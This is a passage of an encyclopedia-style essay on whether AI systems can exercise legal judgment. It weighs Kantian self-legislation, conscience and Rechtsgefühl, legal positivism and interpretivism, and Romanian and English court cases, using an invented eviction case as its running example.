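# Conscience, self-commitment and machine judgment in law and ethics

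## Judgment, conscience and self-commitment: the terms of the dispute

Machine judgment is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people that call for evaluation, such as whether a defendant should stay in custody or whether a family should lose its home. Philosophers and lawyers disagree over whether such a system can judge at all, or only produces outputs that look like judgments. Some hold that judging requires a conscience, a sense of justice, or the power to bind oneself to a norm, and that only persons have these. Functionalists, who define a mental capacity by the role it plays, reply that anything that plays the role has the capacity. The dispute draws on moral philosophy, the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of law. Most of its examples come from courts, because judges have to give reasons and their rulings bind people who never agreed to them.

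### An invented case

A city lets flats at low rent and has a long waiting list. To stop tenants from keeping flats they do not use, the legislature passes a statute under which a tenancy ends if the tenant sleeps elsewhere for sixty consecutive nights, and the court must return the flat to the city on request. Dora Pell has rented her flat for nineteen years. A city bus runs a red light and hits her, and she spends seventy-four nights in hospital. The housing office asks for the flat back. The statute has no exception for illness or for absences the city caused. Almost everyone who hears the story thinks she should keep her home.

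Judge Renner, who gets the case, has five things to do, and the phrase "deciding the case" runs them together.

- She finds the facts. Pell says that the hospital let her go home for one night in the sixth week. The ward log has no such entry, but a neighbour half remembers a light in the window. If Pell did sleep at home that night, neither stretch of absence reaches sixty and the city loses.
- She identifies the law: which sources count, and what they require.
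- She applies it to the facts. If the neighbour is mistaken, this is a matter of comparing seventy-four with sixty.
- She asks whether the result is just.
- She answers for the ruling. She signs it, gives reasons and faces an appeal. If the ruling is wrong, it is also something that she did to Dora Pell.

A program that counted nights from hospital records would do part of the fact-finding and nearly all of the application. Few people on either side would deny that machines can do that much, but they disagree about the rest.

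### Rules, standards and discretion

The sixty-night clause is a rule, like a speed limit, so once the facts are known, the result is fixed. If the legislature had written that a tenant loses a flat she "abandons without good reason", it would have enacted a standard, which leaves the result to judgment, as the duty to drive with reasonable care does. Under a rule, tenants know where they stand, and two officials who agree on the facts will reach the same result. The drawback is a case like Pell's, which the drafters never thought of. A standard would save her home without a strained reading of the law, but it would also leave the next tenant, who has spent three months abroad nursing a sister, unsure how a judge will rule.

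Discretion is the room the law leaves a judge to choose between lawful outcomes. Legislators create it on purpose when they write standards, and by accident when they write rules, because no drafter foresees everything. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992) distinguished the core of a law, where its meaning is settled, from its penumbra, where it is not. If a clause depends on whether a tenant slept "in the flat", seventy-four nights in a hospital bed fall in the core. A hot summer spent sleeping on the building's shared roof falls in the penumbra, and a judge would have to ask what the clause is for. Hart denied that this purpose must be moral, since officials of a wicked regime could fill the gaps with wicked aims. The legal scholar Davis (2019), in *Artificial Wisdom?*, doubts that this would help a machine, which may find evil aims as hard to weigh as good ones.

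### Does saying what the law is take moral judgment?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* records an old maxim, commonly credited to Cicero, Augustine and Aquinas, that an unjust law is not law. If that were the whole truth, Judge Renner could ignore the sixty-night clause. The modern debate is about whether anyone can work out what the law is without also judging what it ought to be.

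Legal positivists say the statute is law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that, on their view, the existence and content of law depend on social facts and not on the law's merits. For Hart the basic fact is a practice among officials, the "rule of recognition", which fixes what counts as a source of law and exists only because officials use it. Judges in Pell's city treat enacted statutes as binding and the legislature enacted this one, so under it she has lost her tenancy, however wrong that may be. It does not follow that Renner ought to evict her, since according to the same entry no positivist infers from a law's validity that subjects should obey it or that judges should apply it. Positivists disagree about how far morality can help determine what the law is. "Inclusive" positivists, Hart among them, allow that officials' own practice may call for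 moral judgment. For example, the American ban on cruel and unusual punishment could cover what people thought cruel when they adopted it or what really is cruel, and which of these it covers is a question of social fact. "Exclusive" positivists such as Joseph Raz hold that moral facts never settle what the law is.

Ronald Dworkin, the American philosopher who was Hart's chief critic, held that social facts alone do not determine the law. On his view, interpretivism, the moral principles that explain why statutes should count at all also determine how a statute changes people's rights. Davis describes the judge's work on this view as two linked judgments. The judgment of fit is descriptive and concerns how well a proposed statement of the law matches the statutes, precedents and other authoritative sources. The judgment of justification is moral and concerns which of the proposals that might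 fit is the most attractive. Renner would compare "sixty nights away ends the tenancy" with "sixty nights away ends the tenancy unless the landlord caused the absence". The first fits the text better, but the second may fit the law as a whole if courts there have long refused to let people profit from their own wrongs. New York's highest court did so in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), when it stopped a murderer from inheriting under his victim's will although the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. If the second proposal fits well enough and is morally more attractive, it is the law, and Pell never lost her tenancy. Moral judgment need not favour the sympathetic party, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism* gives the example of a principle of fair notice, which could give the plain meaning of a text the central role. Pell would then have lost her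 tenancy.

Renner could therefore refuse the city's request on either theory. An interpretivist would say she was reading the law correctly, and a positivist would say she was declining to apply it or changing it. The dispute matters less for machines than it may seem, because Davis finds that all the main schools leave judges some moral judgment to make. Scott Shapiro, an exclusive positivist, accepts that a judge who applies a standard such as unreasonableness may have to judge morally. Raz compares morality to foreign law. A British court may have to apply Polish law to a contract without Polish law becoming part of British law, and judges may likewise have to apply moral standards that are not part of the law. The theories do differ on how much a machine that cannot judge morally could do. An exclusive positivist might let it say what the law is. On Dworkin's view it could assess fit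 but not justification, and even that division is rough, because a judge needs both kinds of judgment to decide how to read statutes.

Formalism and realism are theories about judges, though people often confuse formalism with positivism. Formalists hold that judges decide, or should decide, by legal rules alone. Realists hold that judges also respond to fairness, policy and sympathy. A positivist can also be a realist, and the American legal realists did regard law as a matter of social fact. A formalist Renner orders Pell out, perhaps expressing regret. A realist would expect her to find a way around the clause, possibly by deciding that she believes the neighbour about the light in the window. Experiments on judges can test this prediction.

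### Three capacities

Self-commitment means taking a norm as binding on oneself, so that breaking it counts as one's own failure and not just as a different outcome. If a pocket calculator with a faulty key shows 47 nights instead of 74, the number is wrong by its user's standards, but the calculator has broken no commitment of its own. If Renner miscounts, she has failed at something she undertook to do. Much of the dispute is about whether an advanced AI system is in the calculator's position or in Renner's. Kantians place self-commitment at the centre of judging because they hold that a person is truly bound only by a law she gives herself.

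Legal philosophers disagree about how much commitment a judge needs. Hart required officials to take what he called the internal point of view, which means using a rule to guide and criticise conduct, including their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this use shows in what they do and say. Hart did not require officials to believe in the law's moral authority. Where the law is clearly settled, he thought, a judge may speak of a person's legal duty in a purely technical sense. The legal philosopher John Gardner imagined such a judge saying, "That's how they pay me to talk." Eleftheriadis (2023) argues in *Legal Judgment as Self-Mastery* that judging demands more. In his view, the law gives judges reasons that override even the personal reasons most important to them, so judging requires "internal governance of our thoughts and emotions". The two accounts set very different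 tests for a machine. An observer could largely check Hart's by watching whether a system applies the rule steadily and corrects its own lapses. It is much less clear what would count as evidence that a system has emotions or governs them.

A sense of justice is the capacity to understand, apply and act from principles of fair treatment. Acting from these principles is the demanding part, because it requires being motivated by them. A judge who treats a litigant fairly only because she fears reversal by a higher court acts in line with the principles but not from them. German jurists use a related term, *Rechtsgefühl*, for a feeling for what is right in law.

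Legal conscience is a judge's inner check on whether a ruling is lawful and just, as distinct from her private moral opinions. If Renner thought that cities should not own housing at all, that would be a private opinion and should not influence Pell's case. Her unease at a landlord who gains from an accident it caused is harder to classify. She feels it as a person, but she can also state it as a principle, find that principle in earlier rulings and let the city's lawyer argue against it.

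### Judicial conscience before the Romanian Constitutional Court

Romania's Constitutional Court has ruled twice on whether a judge may rely on anything of this kind. The dispute began over a provision in the Code of Criminal Procedure that told courts to weigh each piece of evidence according to their conviction. The phrase came from the continental doctrine of "intimate conviction", the judge's inner certainty about what the evidence proves. On 23 May 2001 the court held the provision unconstitutional because under the constitution judges "are subject only to the law". Negru's study of how the doctrine changed, *De la intima convingere, la propria convingere a judecătorului*, reports that the court's only argument was that the constituent assembly had voted down an amendment adding "and to their intimate conviction". Danileț (2025) points out that the decision did not distinguish a judge's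 personal moral conscience from her professional legal conscience. The publicist Horațiu Pepine complained at the time that the decision attacked real discernment as much as disguised arbitrariness, and replaced both with procedures. Others concluded instead that a magistrate who follows her own conviction decides subjectively, which the law cannot accept.

The court returned to the question on 17 November 2015. A new provision let trial courts, as a fallback, gather evidence on their own initiative when they needed it to form their conviction. This time the court accepted the idea. It described conviction as the state of a person who applies the law in good faith and is at peace with her own moral conscience, and it said that a judge's rulings rest on a "legal conscience" that forms only after the parties have finished contesting the case. In the court's view, such conviction, reached under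 the law through rigorous analysis of the facts, guarantees justice rather than obstructing it. To reconcile this with the 2001 decision, the judges explained that the old provision had let a court follow its "conscience", an intuitive and variable personal feeling. They added that no judge may convict on conscience once the evidence rules out a conviction.

The 2015 decision presents conscience as both a foundation of good judging and a threat to it, and the Romanian word, *conștiință*, adds to the ambiguity because it also means consciousness. The distinction people draw from the decision, between moral and legal conscience, is clearer than the decision itself and comes partly from Danileț's reading. Both rulings concern the weighing of evidence, so they would help Renner with the neighbour's testimony but not with an unjust statute.

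They do suggest that a legal conscience can be told from a private one by how the judge formed it. Negru recounts that Moldova's Constitutional Court said something similar in 2017. It described a judge's "own conviction" as the certainty she reaches after examining all the evidence objectively and as the law directs, and said she must give reasons for admitting some of it and rejecting the rest. Procedure may not be enough, however, because a professional conscience can still reflect the doctrine of the state that trained the judge. Ifrim, in *The Evolution of the Judge's Intimate Conviction* (2024), traces how the Romanian magistrate's legal conscience had to be freed from ideas of social class before it could protect the rule of law.

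### Two questions

People who argue about machine judges often conflate two questions. The first, about minds and machines, is whether a machine can have self-commitment, a legal conscience or a sense of justice. The second, about law and political authority, is whether a judgment needs them to be legitimate, meaning that the people under it have good reason to treat it as binding even when they think it mistaken. Proof that a machine has no conscience does not establish that it must be barred from ruling on Pell's tenancy, and Pell might not be bound by its decision even if it rules as wisely as Renner.

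The answers combine in four ways.

| Can a machine have these capacities? | Does a legitimate judgment need them? | What follows for Pell's case |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A machine might judge it, but someone must first show that this machine has the capacities |
| Yes | No | A machine might judge it, and its ruling would stand or fall on other grounds |
| No | Yes | A person must judge it; a machine may count the nights and look up the precedents |
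| No | No | A machine without a conscience might judge it, if its ruling meets whatever other tests legitimacy sets |

Davis leans towards the third row, and his argument needs three separate claims: legal practice requires moral judgment, moral judgment requires a first-person standpoint (that of the one who must decide, rather than of someone describing or predicting the decision), and computers cannot attain such a standpoint. A critic can accept any two of these and reject the other.

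The table also simplifies the dispute. Someone might think that machines have a sense of justice but not self-commitment, or that conscience matters when Renner asks whether the result is just but not when she counts the nights. Legitimacy may also depend on something other than the three capacities, such as whether the judge is subject to the same law as Pell. In that case, even a machine with a conscience would have no authority to take Pell's flat.

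## The view that a judge must bind herself to the law

The main argument for tying judgment to self-commitment comes from Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) and his modern followers. Applied to a machine judge, the argument is as follows.

1. A norm binds an agent only if the agent takes it as binding.
2. To take a norm as binding is to legislate for oneself.
3. The principles of a programmed or trained system come from the people who built it, so the system does not legislate for itself.
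4. Such a system may therefore conform to a norm, but the norm does not bind it.
5. Nobody can judge under a law that does not bind her as a judge.
6. Such a system therefore cannot judge.

Suppose the housing office's program counts Dora Pell's seventy-four nights in hospital and prints an order ending her tenancy. The order matches the statute, but if the argument is sound, the program has not obeyed it, just as a time lock that shuts a shop at six does not obey the rule on closing hours.

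### Kant and Korsgaard on giving oneself a law

Kant contrasted autonomy, or living under a law of one's own, with heteronomy, or living under a law that comes from somewhere else. *Autonomy Without Paradox* (Kleingeld and Willaschek, 2019) explains why most of his readers think he needed the contrast. If God, nature or tradition imposed morality on people, it would bind them only as long as they had an interest in obeying, such as the hope of a reward. Kant thought moral duties hold whatever a person wants, so on the usual reading he traced them to her own reason. He wrote that the will "must also be viewed as self-legislating". Its basic principle is the categorical imperative, which permits people to act only on principles that they could will as laws for everyone.

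Motives matter a great deal on this account. Crowell's *Commitment* gives the example of helping a stranger. Someone who helps out of sympathy might not have helped in another mood, but someone who helps because she ought to has a reason that does not depend on her feelings. If Judge Renner spared Pell out of pity, or evicted her to please a minister who controls promotions, either ruling would be heteronomous.

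Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher, has developed an ambitious modern version of the theory. She starts from the fact that people can notice their impulses and ask whether these are reasons to act. According to O'Shea's reconstruction of her argument in *A Law of One's Own*, this awareness divides a person from her impulses, and she can act as one agent again only by adopting a principle. The principle has to be her own, because she would have no reason to accept one from outside.

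People find such principles in what Korsgaard calls practical identities, each "a description under which you value yourself", such as parent, vegetarian or judge. An identity gives a person reasons and rules out some acts incompatible with being that sort of person. She can give up any one of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard concludes that whoever values anything must also value herself as a being who needs reasons, and that this commits her to the moral law. An agent therefore constitutes herself through the identities and principles she endorses on reflection. *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity* (Bagnoli 2021) explains that, on this view, a person can refuse what morality demands, but she loses some of her unity as an agent and becomes alienated from herself. If Renner took a bribe, she would be acting against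 a description under which she values herself, whereas a program that printed the wrong order would have no such self to damage.

People can also be heteronomous. Korsgaard's example is Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*, who lets Emma Woodhouse guide her instead of following principles of her own. A judge who always ruled as a senior colleague advised would be heteronomous in the same way.

### The magistrate who would not put his beliefs aside

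Renner did not write the sixty-night clause and may dislike it, so how can it be a law she gives herself? Eleftheriadis answers that responsibility for an institution falls first on those who create it and then on those who act under it. Every citizen bears this second responsibility, but officials bear the most. He was inspired by the Roman jurist Ulpian, who called lawyers the priests of justice.

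Eleftheriadis argues that judges must put the law's reasons before their own, in feeling as well as in thought. He admits that "an ethical duty to set aside ethics sounds paradoxical", and tries to remove the paradox by distinguishing public reasons from private ones. On his account, a judge changes other people's lives and may do so only as the law publicly requires, whatever she or anyone else privately wishes.

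His example is Richard Page, a magistrate in Kent. When he was appointed in 1999, Page swore to do right to all manner of people according to law, "without fear or favour, affection or ill will". In July 2014 he sat on a panel hearing a same-sex couple's application to adopt a child. Nobody opposed the adoption and a social worker's full report supported it, but Page objected and declined to sign the order. He told a disciplinary panel that he knew his duty was to do what was best for the child, and that his starting point was that a man and a woman were best. The panel found that he did not appreciate "the distinction between beliefs and judgment". He received a reprimand and remedial training. He repeated his view on BBC television in March 2015 and lost his office a year later.

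The Court of Appeal dismissed Page's case in 2021. In the lead judgment in *Page v Lord Chancellor & Ors*, Underhill (2021) wrote that many judges hold strong beliefs, often religious ones, and are entitled to hold them, but that they must put those beliefs aside, so far as necessary, and go by the law and the evidence. He thought a Christian member of the disciplinary panel had put the point best by calling himself "a District Judge first and foremost when applying the law". In Korsgaard's terms, that judge was ranking two practical identities. The Law Gazette reported that a second appeal judge saw in Page a "profound misunderstanding of the responsibilities of a judge as a public servant".

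The case supports Eleftheriadis on what a judge owes. It gives less support to the claim that self-commitment makes someone a judge, because Page kept to his principle through a reprimand, a training course and the loss of his post. He lacked a commitment to decide by the law and the evidence, so step 5 has to mean commitment to the law in particular.

No one examined how Page governed his emotions either. The disciplinary panel called the honesty of his opinion irrelevant, and its chair testified that the panel had considered how the broadcast would look to a bystander. A judge would have satisfied the panel whether he had mastered a strong prejudice or never felt one. A machine without religious beliefs would not obviously do worse on that test, although a system trained on human writing could well have absorbed Page's preconception about families.

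H. L. A. Hart and John Gardner would reject step 5 as it stands. Hart thought it "extreme" to treat legal obligation as a kind of moral obligation. Gardner describes a judge who talks as she is paid to talk and says she is only doing her job. Such a judge could tell Pell that the law requires her to leave, even if the judge does not think the statute deserves anyone's respect.

Kantians can reply that Gardner's judge is less detached than she sounds. She accepted the job and, if she sits in England, swore an oath. Crowell suggests that a promise may be the simplest form of self-binding, and by swearing the oath a judge adopts as her own a body of law that other people wrote. If she follows the statute only for her salary, a large enough bribe would lead her to ignore it, which seems a good reason to want judges who are committed to the law. But this does not show that an uncommitted judge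 fails to judge. Her rulings bind the parties, and an appeal court that found them lawful and impartial would hardly set them aside because her work bored her. Step 5 is therefore more convincing as an ideal for judges than as a condition for making a judgment.

### The freedom to deviate

Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, reaches a conclusion close to step 4 by a different argument. He considers a proposal by the legal scholars Casey and Niblett for "micro-directives", rules that a computer tailors to one person at one moment. A driver with twelve years' experience might get a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. A controller in the car could then enforce the limit, and the driver could not stop it or decide for herself whether to comply. Günther contrasts this with a speed bump, which still lets her choose between slowing down and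 damaging her car.

Günther thinks that such a system no longer involves following a norm. People subject to a norm have to understand it and choose to adopt it, and they are always in fact free to break it, even if they have no right to and face heavy penalties. This freedom separates human conduct under norms from the operation of a machine. Graves (2020) argues more generally in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self* that a norm obliges people without compelling them, supplies a standard for assessing what they do, and leaves room for failure. If nobody could fail to meet the standard, the force of a norm would be no different from that of a physical cause.

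This describes the speed controller well. It describes trained systems less well, because a language model does not work through a list of rules its makers wrote, and it can produce an answer that its instructions forbid. Günther could fairly object that an unexpected output is not yet a decision to deviate. But then an observer could no longer use the freedom to deviate as a separate test, because it presupposes a will, and whether a machine could have one is disputed.

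Kant's own theory raises a further difficulty because, as Kleingeld and Willaschek note, he held that the moral law is valid for all rational beings, including God. Only beings whose inclinations can tempt them to break the law experience it as a command, but it would still hold for a being that was never tempted. Someone who follows Kant this far cannot exclude a machine merely because it would never be tempted to take a bribe. She would have to show that it is not a rational being in Kant's sense.

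Günther has little objection to judges using AI tools to weigh the circumstances of a negligence case, and he describes the use of computers in court as a question of degree. But he fears that perfect enforcement would make responsibility unnecessary and that people would lose the habit of moral judgment.

### Commitment and precommitment

"Binding oneself" can also mean something closer to the speed controller. Before his ship passed the Sirens, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the song without steering towards it. Günther, following the social theorist Jon Elster, describes this as a technique for compensating for weakness of will. This is precommitment, which means arranging matters now so that one cannot act otherwise later, or can do so only at serious loss. Commitment leaves one able to act otherwise, but doing so counts as a failure.

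Crowell uses the same scene to distinguish physical restraint from a promise. Ropes restrict a prisoner only until he escapes, but a promise still binds the person who has broken it. If the ropes had snapped and Ulysses had swum to the Sirens, escaping the ropes would not itself have broken any obligation, but his crew could have reproached him if he had promised them to stay aboard.

Good judges rely on both self-binding and commitment. The Lord Chief Justice told Page that, given his beliefs, he should have recused himself (stood aside) from the adoption case. Recusal resembles self-binding, since a judge who knows she cannot trust herself in a certain kind of case arranges not to hear it. It also depends on commitment, because she has to care about impartiality before she will stand aside.

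Much of what engineers do to make a system dependable also resembles the ropes that held Ulysses. A city could build its program so that it cannot issue an eviction order against anyone in hospital. Pell would be safer, but the program would not be keeping a commitment to her. It would not even have precommitted itself, as Ulysses did when he ordered his men to tie him up, because the city would have imposed the restriction. Günther's example of smart contracts is similar. These contracts carry out both sides of a bargain automatically, which removes the risk of a broken promise because nobody has a promise to keep.

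### Can a self-made law bind?

The distinction between ropes and promises helps the Kantian only if self-made laws bind. An old reason to doubt that they do is that whoever makes a law can normally repeal it. If Renner is subject to the law only because she imposed it on herself, it seems she could release herself on the morning of Pell's hearing, and a law she can drop whenever it becomes inconvenient hardly constrains her.

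O'Shea turns this worry into a dilemma for anyone who thinks that all practical authority is self-made. If Renner has a reason to adopt one law over another, that reason had authority before she legislated, so her legislating was redundant. If she has no such reason, her choice was arbitrary.

Sharon Street, a philosopher in the tradition of David Hume, accepts the second alternative. On her view, a person's reasons come from her own judgments, which need only be consistent with one another. For example, nobody can consistently resolve both to always maximise profit and never to profit from unsafe working conditions. But consistency does little to protect the people who come before a court because, as Graves points out, a dishonest man can carry out his plan with perfect consistency.

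Korsgaard replies that no agent can repeal the basic law, because nobody can act without valuing herself as a being who needs reasons. Bagnoli reports the philosopher David Enoch's objection that some people may be content to be "shmagents", who do things without caring whether they meet Korsgaard's standard for agents. O'Shea thinks the basic law gives too little guidance even to those who do care, since it forbids some identities and requires others but leaves people to weigh the rest largely on their own. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* argues that two of her main arguments do not show that Harriet Smith acts wrongly. Korsgaard herself admits that one of them establishes only a law that an egoist also follows. The other is compatible with a morality in which being good means obeying God, or obeying Emma.

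Kleingeld and Willaschek offer the Kantian a simpler solution by denying that Kant thought people make the moral law. On their reading, it is a fundamental principle of practical reason and has no legislator, much like the principle of non-contradiction. People recognise its authority when they deliberate, but they did not enact it and so cannot repeal it. Kleingeld and Willaschek take Kant's talk of legislation to concern particular duties, such as not lying, and to describe a test in which people must act as if their principles were to become laws for everyone. Kleingeld (2023) stresses in *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law* that the thesis is mainly negative, namely that Kant nowhere states unequivocally that the moral law is self-legislated. Scholars still disagree about how much of the idea of self-legislation he kept. It has also been suggested that he eventually abandoned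 his principle of autonomy, but Baiasu (2023) replies in *How Far Do We Self-legislate?* that he would not have needed to.

This seems the best answer to the paradox, but it weakens the argument about machines. If being bound means recognising a valid principle in deliberation, step 2 is false as it stands, and it matters much less who supplied the principle. O'Shea's own proposal has a similar effect. He revives an older tradition, exemplified by the German rationalist Christian Wolff, in which people do not make the laws that bind them but can make those laws their own by grasping the reasons for them. This suits judges, who apply statutes that other people wrote. On this view, a machine would need to understand and adopt the reasons for a law, and it could do so even if somebody else had given it the law.

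### Haugeland and Rouse on the authority of commitments

The same problem arises outside Kant's theory. The American philosopher John Haugeland held that a person can bind herself by resolutely taking responsibility for a way of life, and that the authority of such a commitment "comes from nowhere other than itself". Joseph Rouse objected that the commitment would then only seem to have authority. Borrowing a comparison from Kierkegaard, he likened it to a monarch in a country where revolution is legitimate. In Rouse's view, philosophers should ask how something already at stake in a situation comes to bind people. For Renner, what is at stake would be Pell's home and a practice of judging that existed before she joined it.

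Crowell defends Haugeland with the help of Martin Heidegger. A lecturer who is trying to be a teacher may notice that the blackboard is badly placed, but to someone indifferent to teaching it would be neither well nor badly placed. She can stop being a teacher, and then the norms of teaching no longer bind her. But according to Crowell, she cannot give up being answerable for what she treats as a reason, because that is part of being a self at all. So a person can give up any particular commitment but is still responsible for accounting for the change. Renner may resign, or come to think the statute wicked, but she will still owe Pell an explanation.

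Rouse seems right that a judge's obligations do not depend on her resolve alone. Graves illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. A speaker can choose whether to call a coin copper, but once she does, she is committed to its melting at 1084°C whether or not she wants to be, and people who know about metals will hold her to that. Likewise, if Renner finds that Pell slept elsewhere for seventy-four nights, other lawyers will hold her to what follows from the finding. Crowell's point still holds, however, because other people's demands do not settle what she should accept as a reason. Together, the two points give the Kantian a demanding standard for machines. Users could hold a system to the consequences of its statements without settling whether anything was at stake for the system when it got them wrong.

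### The parity objection from upbringing

The objection to machines in step 3 is that their principles came from others. But Renner's principles came from her parents, her teachers and a law school. If getting principles from others prevents a machine from being bound, it should prevent her from being bound too.

Kantians can reply that their test does not depend on where an identity came from. On Korsgaard's account, a person may get an identity from her family, and it becomes a source of reasons for her when she endorses it on reflection. Crowell's version, also drawn from Heidegger, concedes even more to the objection. People never have full power over their own being, because they start with a body, a history and a society that they did not choose. But they cannot treat these merely as causes. They have to decide which to accept as reasons, and they are answerable to others for the decision.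 If Renner grew up hearing that council tenants are idle, her childhood explains why the thought comes to her when she reads Pell's file, but she still has to ask whether it is a reason to evict Pell.

The reply answers the parity objection, but only by giving up step 3 as it stands. The fact that engineers installed a principle in a system no longer shows that the system cannot be bound by it. That depends on whether the system can examine the principle, keep or reject it because of what it finds, and count a lapse as its own failure.

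A Kantian might defend the step by arguing that training differs in kind from upbringing, because parents give reasons and children can argue back. But upbringing starts well before children can respond much to reasons, as Günther's example of teaching small children not to run across the road at a red light suggests. A more promising argument is that developers can retrain a system whenever they like, without its agreement, so any commitments it had would last only as long as its owners wished. That is a serious reason not to rely on those commitments, but it doesn't show that the system had none before it was retrained, just as the possibility of brainwashing doesn't show that Renner has none.

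Korsgaard herself weakens the appeal to programming. She remarks that even someone who believed herself to be preprogrammed would, to do anything, have to "simply ignore the fact" that she was programmed and decide as if she were free. The remark applies to a machine only if the machine has to decide what to do, and a system that merely computes an output may have nothing to decide.

The argument therefore excludes any system that applies a principle without being able to question it, such as the program that counts nights or the speed controller, though these may still be useful to a judge who can question principles. It does not exclude a system that could review its principles and hold itself to the ones it accepted. Present language models are hard to place because they can criticise their own instructions when asked, but only tests can show whether the criticism affects what they then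 do. To rule out every possible machine, a Kantian would also need the premise that nothing people build could ever occupy a first-person standpoint, which the argument from self-legislation does not establish.

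## The view that judging takes conscience and a first-person standpoint

On Kant's account, conscience makes a person notice when she breaks a law she has bound herself to, even if she would prefer not to. Many lawyers who doubt that a machine could judge have something like this in mind. Kılıç (2021), in *Transhumanist Representations of Legal Reason and Onto-Robotic Forms of Existence*, writes that robotic judges will not be capable of justice, fairness or conscience, and that artificial reason cannot replace a criminal judge who decides on personal conviction. Anyone defending this position has to explain what conscience or feeling contributes to a judgment that reasoning alone could not.

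### Kant's inner court

Kant called conscience the consciousness of an inner court. In the passage excerpted in The Mind is Metaphor's *Consciousness of an inner court in the human being*, practical understanding supplies the rule, the power of judgment determines whether the person did something that falls under it, and reason gives the verdict. An earlier set of lecture notes, which Pasanek (2010) excerpts in *The inner judicial proceeding of conscience may be aptly compared*, adds an accuser and casts self-love as the defence advocate. Suppose Judge Renner orders Dora Pell's eviction and later wonders whether she ruled quickly to clear her afternoon. Renner's self-love would plead that the statute left her no choice.

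In conscience, a person is both accused and judge, so one would expect her to acquit herself. In *Kant’s Conception of Conscience*, Eldem explains that Kant guarded against this by having her imagine a judge who sees all her motives, a "scrutinizer of hearts". Kant identified this judge with God, but thought that someone without religious belief could still have a conscience if she had moral principles. Standing before such a judge fills a person with awe, a combination of respect and fear. In *Kant’s Theory of Conscience*, Kahn finds that Kant’s text favours the view that conscience declares people deserving of punishment but does not itself punish them.

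Kant also claimed that conscience cannot err, which seems implausible given that fanatics can be sincere. Eldem reads this claim narrowly. Renner may be wrong that she ought to evict Pell, but she can't be wrong about whether she believes it or whether she has examined herself. Conscience therefore guarantees that she is sincere, but not that her ruling is right. Even this narrower claim is hard to reconcile with Kant's view that people can feign conviction to themselves.

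In the inner court of conscience, Renner judges herself, not Pell. According to the lecture notes that Eldem discusses, conscience cannot settle questions of justice between people, which are a matter for the understanding. So on Kant's account, a system without a conscience might still decide Pell's case correctly. But it would lack the self-examination that Kant required before an action, in which a person checks that she has not overlooked any fact she knows, such as the neighbour's memory of a light in the window. A programmer could have a system search the file for evidence it had overlooked, but this would not reproduce the way Renner would blame herself if she overlooked the neighbour.

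### Rechtsgefühl and the feeling before the argument

German jurists gave feeling a larger part in judgment. In *Feelings about Law/Justice* (edited by Keiser, Olson and Reimer, 2023), the judge and legal theorist Jeanne Gaakeer traces the word *Rechtsgefühl* to Heinrich von Kleist's *Michael Kohlhaas* (1810), a novella about a horse dealer who takes up arms when the courts deny him redress. Scholars have since used the word in at least fourteen ways. The two relevant here are the outrage of a person whose rights have been violated and a jurist's practised sense of the right result.

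Rudolf von Jhering, a nineteenth-century German jurist, wrote mainly about the outrage. He held that law, like love, draws its force from feeling, and that the intellect cannot make up for a missing feeling. But he did not think the feeling was inborn, writing that "it is law that has produced the sense of right". Max Rümelin, writing in 1925, similarly described a judge's intuition as the sum of what she has learned and experienced of the law. This would explain how an experienced judge can sense that a result is wrong before she can say why. It also makes it harder to exclude machines from judging, because a system trained on a century of rulings might acquire much of the same sense. Rümelin thought, however, that a good judge also needed a certain character, which intellectual achievement could not replace.

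Phenomenologists, who study how things appear in experience, make a stronger claim. Haenni (2012), in *Emotion and Law*, takes it from the German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928). Kant had argued that nobody could perceive a tree in space without already having the idea of space. Scheler thought that, similarly, nobody could experience an act as unjust without a prior capacity to respond for or against things. He called this capacity "intentional feeling", meaning feeling directed at an object, as anger at an eviction is directed at the eviction. Haenni concludes that a judge decides a case in two steps, first grasping the facts through feeling, which sorts the important ones from the rest, and then reasoning about them. For example, the sixty-night statute doesn't make it relevant who owned the bus that hit Pell. Renner notices that it was the city's bus because something about the case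 already strikes her as unfair.

Haenni also gives examples from Swiss law. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court requires officials to treat equal circumstances equally and unequal ones unequally, but that formula does not specify which differences count. The court also strikes down a lawyer's fee as arbitrary if the fee is so disproportionate that it offends the common sense of justice. Haenni accepts that technical regulations often need no such evaluation, and that a feeling never justifies a ruling, since the losing party has a right to reasons. She adds that judges should keep checking their sense of justice against precedent, legal scholarship and the attitudes of their society.

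The argument shows that something has to pick out the relevant facts before legal reasoning can start, but it is less clear that this has to be a feeling. A system might pick out the owner of the bus because earlier rulings depended on whether a landlord was at fault. Scheler's followers could answer that those rulings record what earlier judges felt, so the system would be relying on their feelings.

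### Three premises about moral judgment

Davis develops a version of that answer. His three premises are that law needs moral judgment, that moral judgment needs a first-person standpoint, and that AI cannot attain one. He admits that he does not fully argue for any of them, and he supports some much more fully than others.

Davis's case that legal practice needs moral judgment is the most complete, because it rests on points that rival schools of legal philosophy concede. He argues more briefly that moral judgment needs a standpoint. If moral claims only express preferences, someone must have those preferences. Even if moral questions have objectively right answers, Davis thinks a standpoint is probably necessary, since science may be unable to detect those answers.

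He finds some confirmation in how people would teach morality to a machine. They could give it general principles, or examples of right conduct in which to find a pattern. They could also have it adjust principles and examples to each other, a method known as reflective equilibrium, but then they would have to supply rules for settling conflicts between the two. Whichever method they chose, a person would have made the original moral judgments. The system would inherit that person's mistakes, and it might need new guidance whenever circumstances or values changed.

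Davis spends most of the essay arguing that AI cannot attain a first-person standpoint, but he only shows that this is plausible. He says that computers seem explicable in purely material terms, while science has not yet explained consciousness, free will or the self in a way that someone making a decision could use. Korsgaard's remark about people who believe they are programmed applies here too, since a judge who became convinced that free will is an illusion would still have to decide.

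Davis allows that more modest findings can help. In experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet, brain activity associated with a wrist movement began well before people felt they had decided to move. Further experiments suggested that they could still stop themselves. A judge might learn from this to hold back her first reaction, but she could not use a theory on which no one exists to do so.

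### Reckoning, judgment and caring

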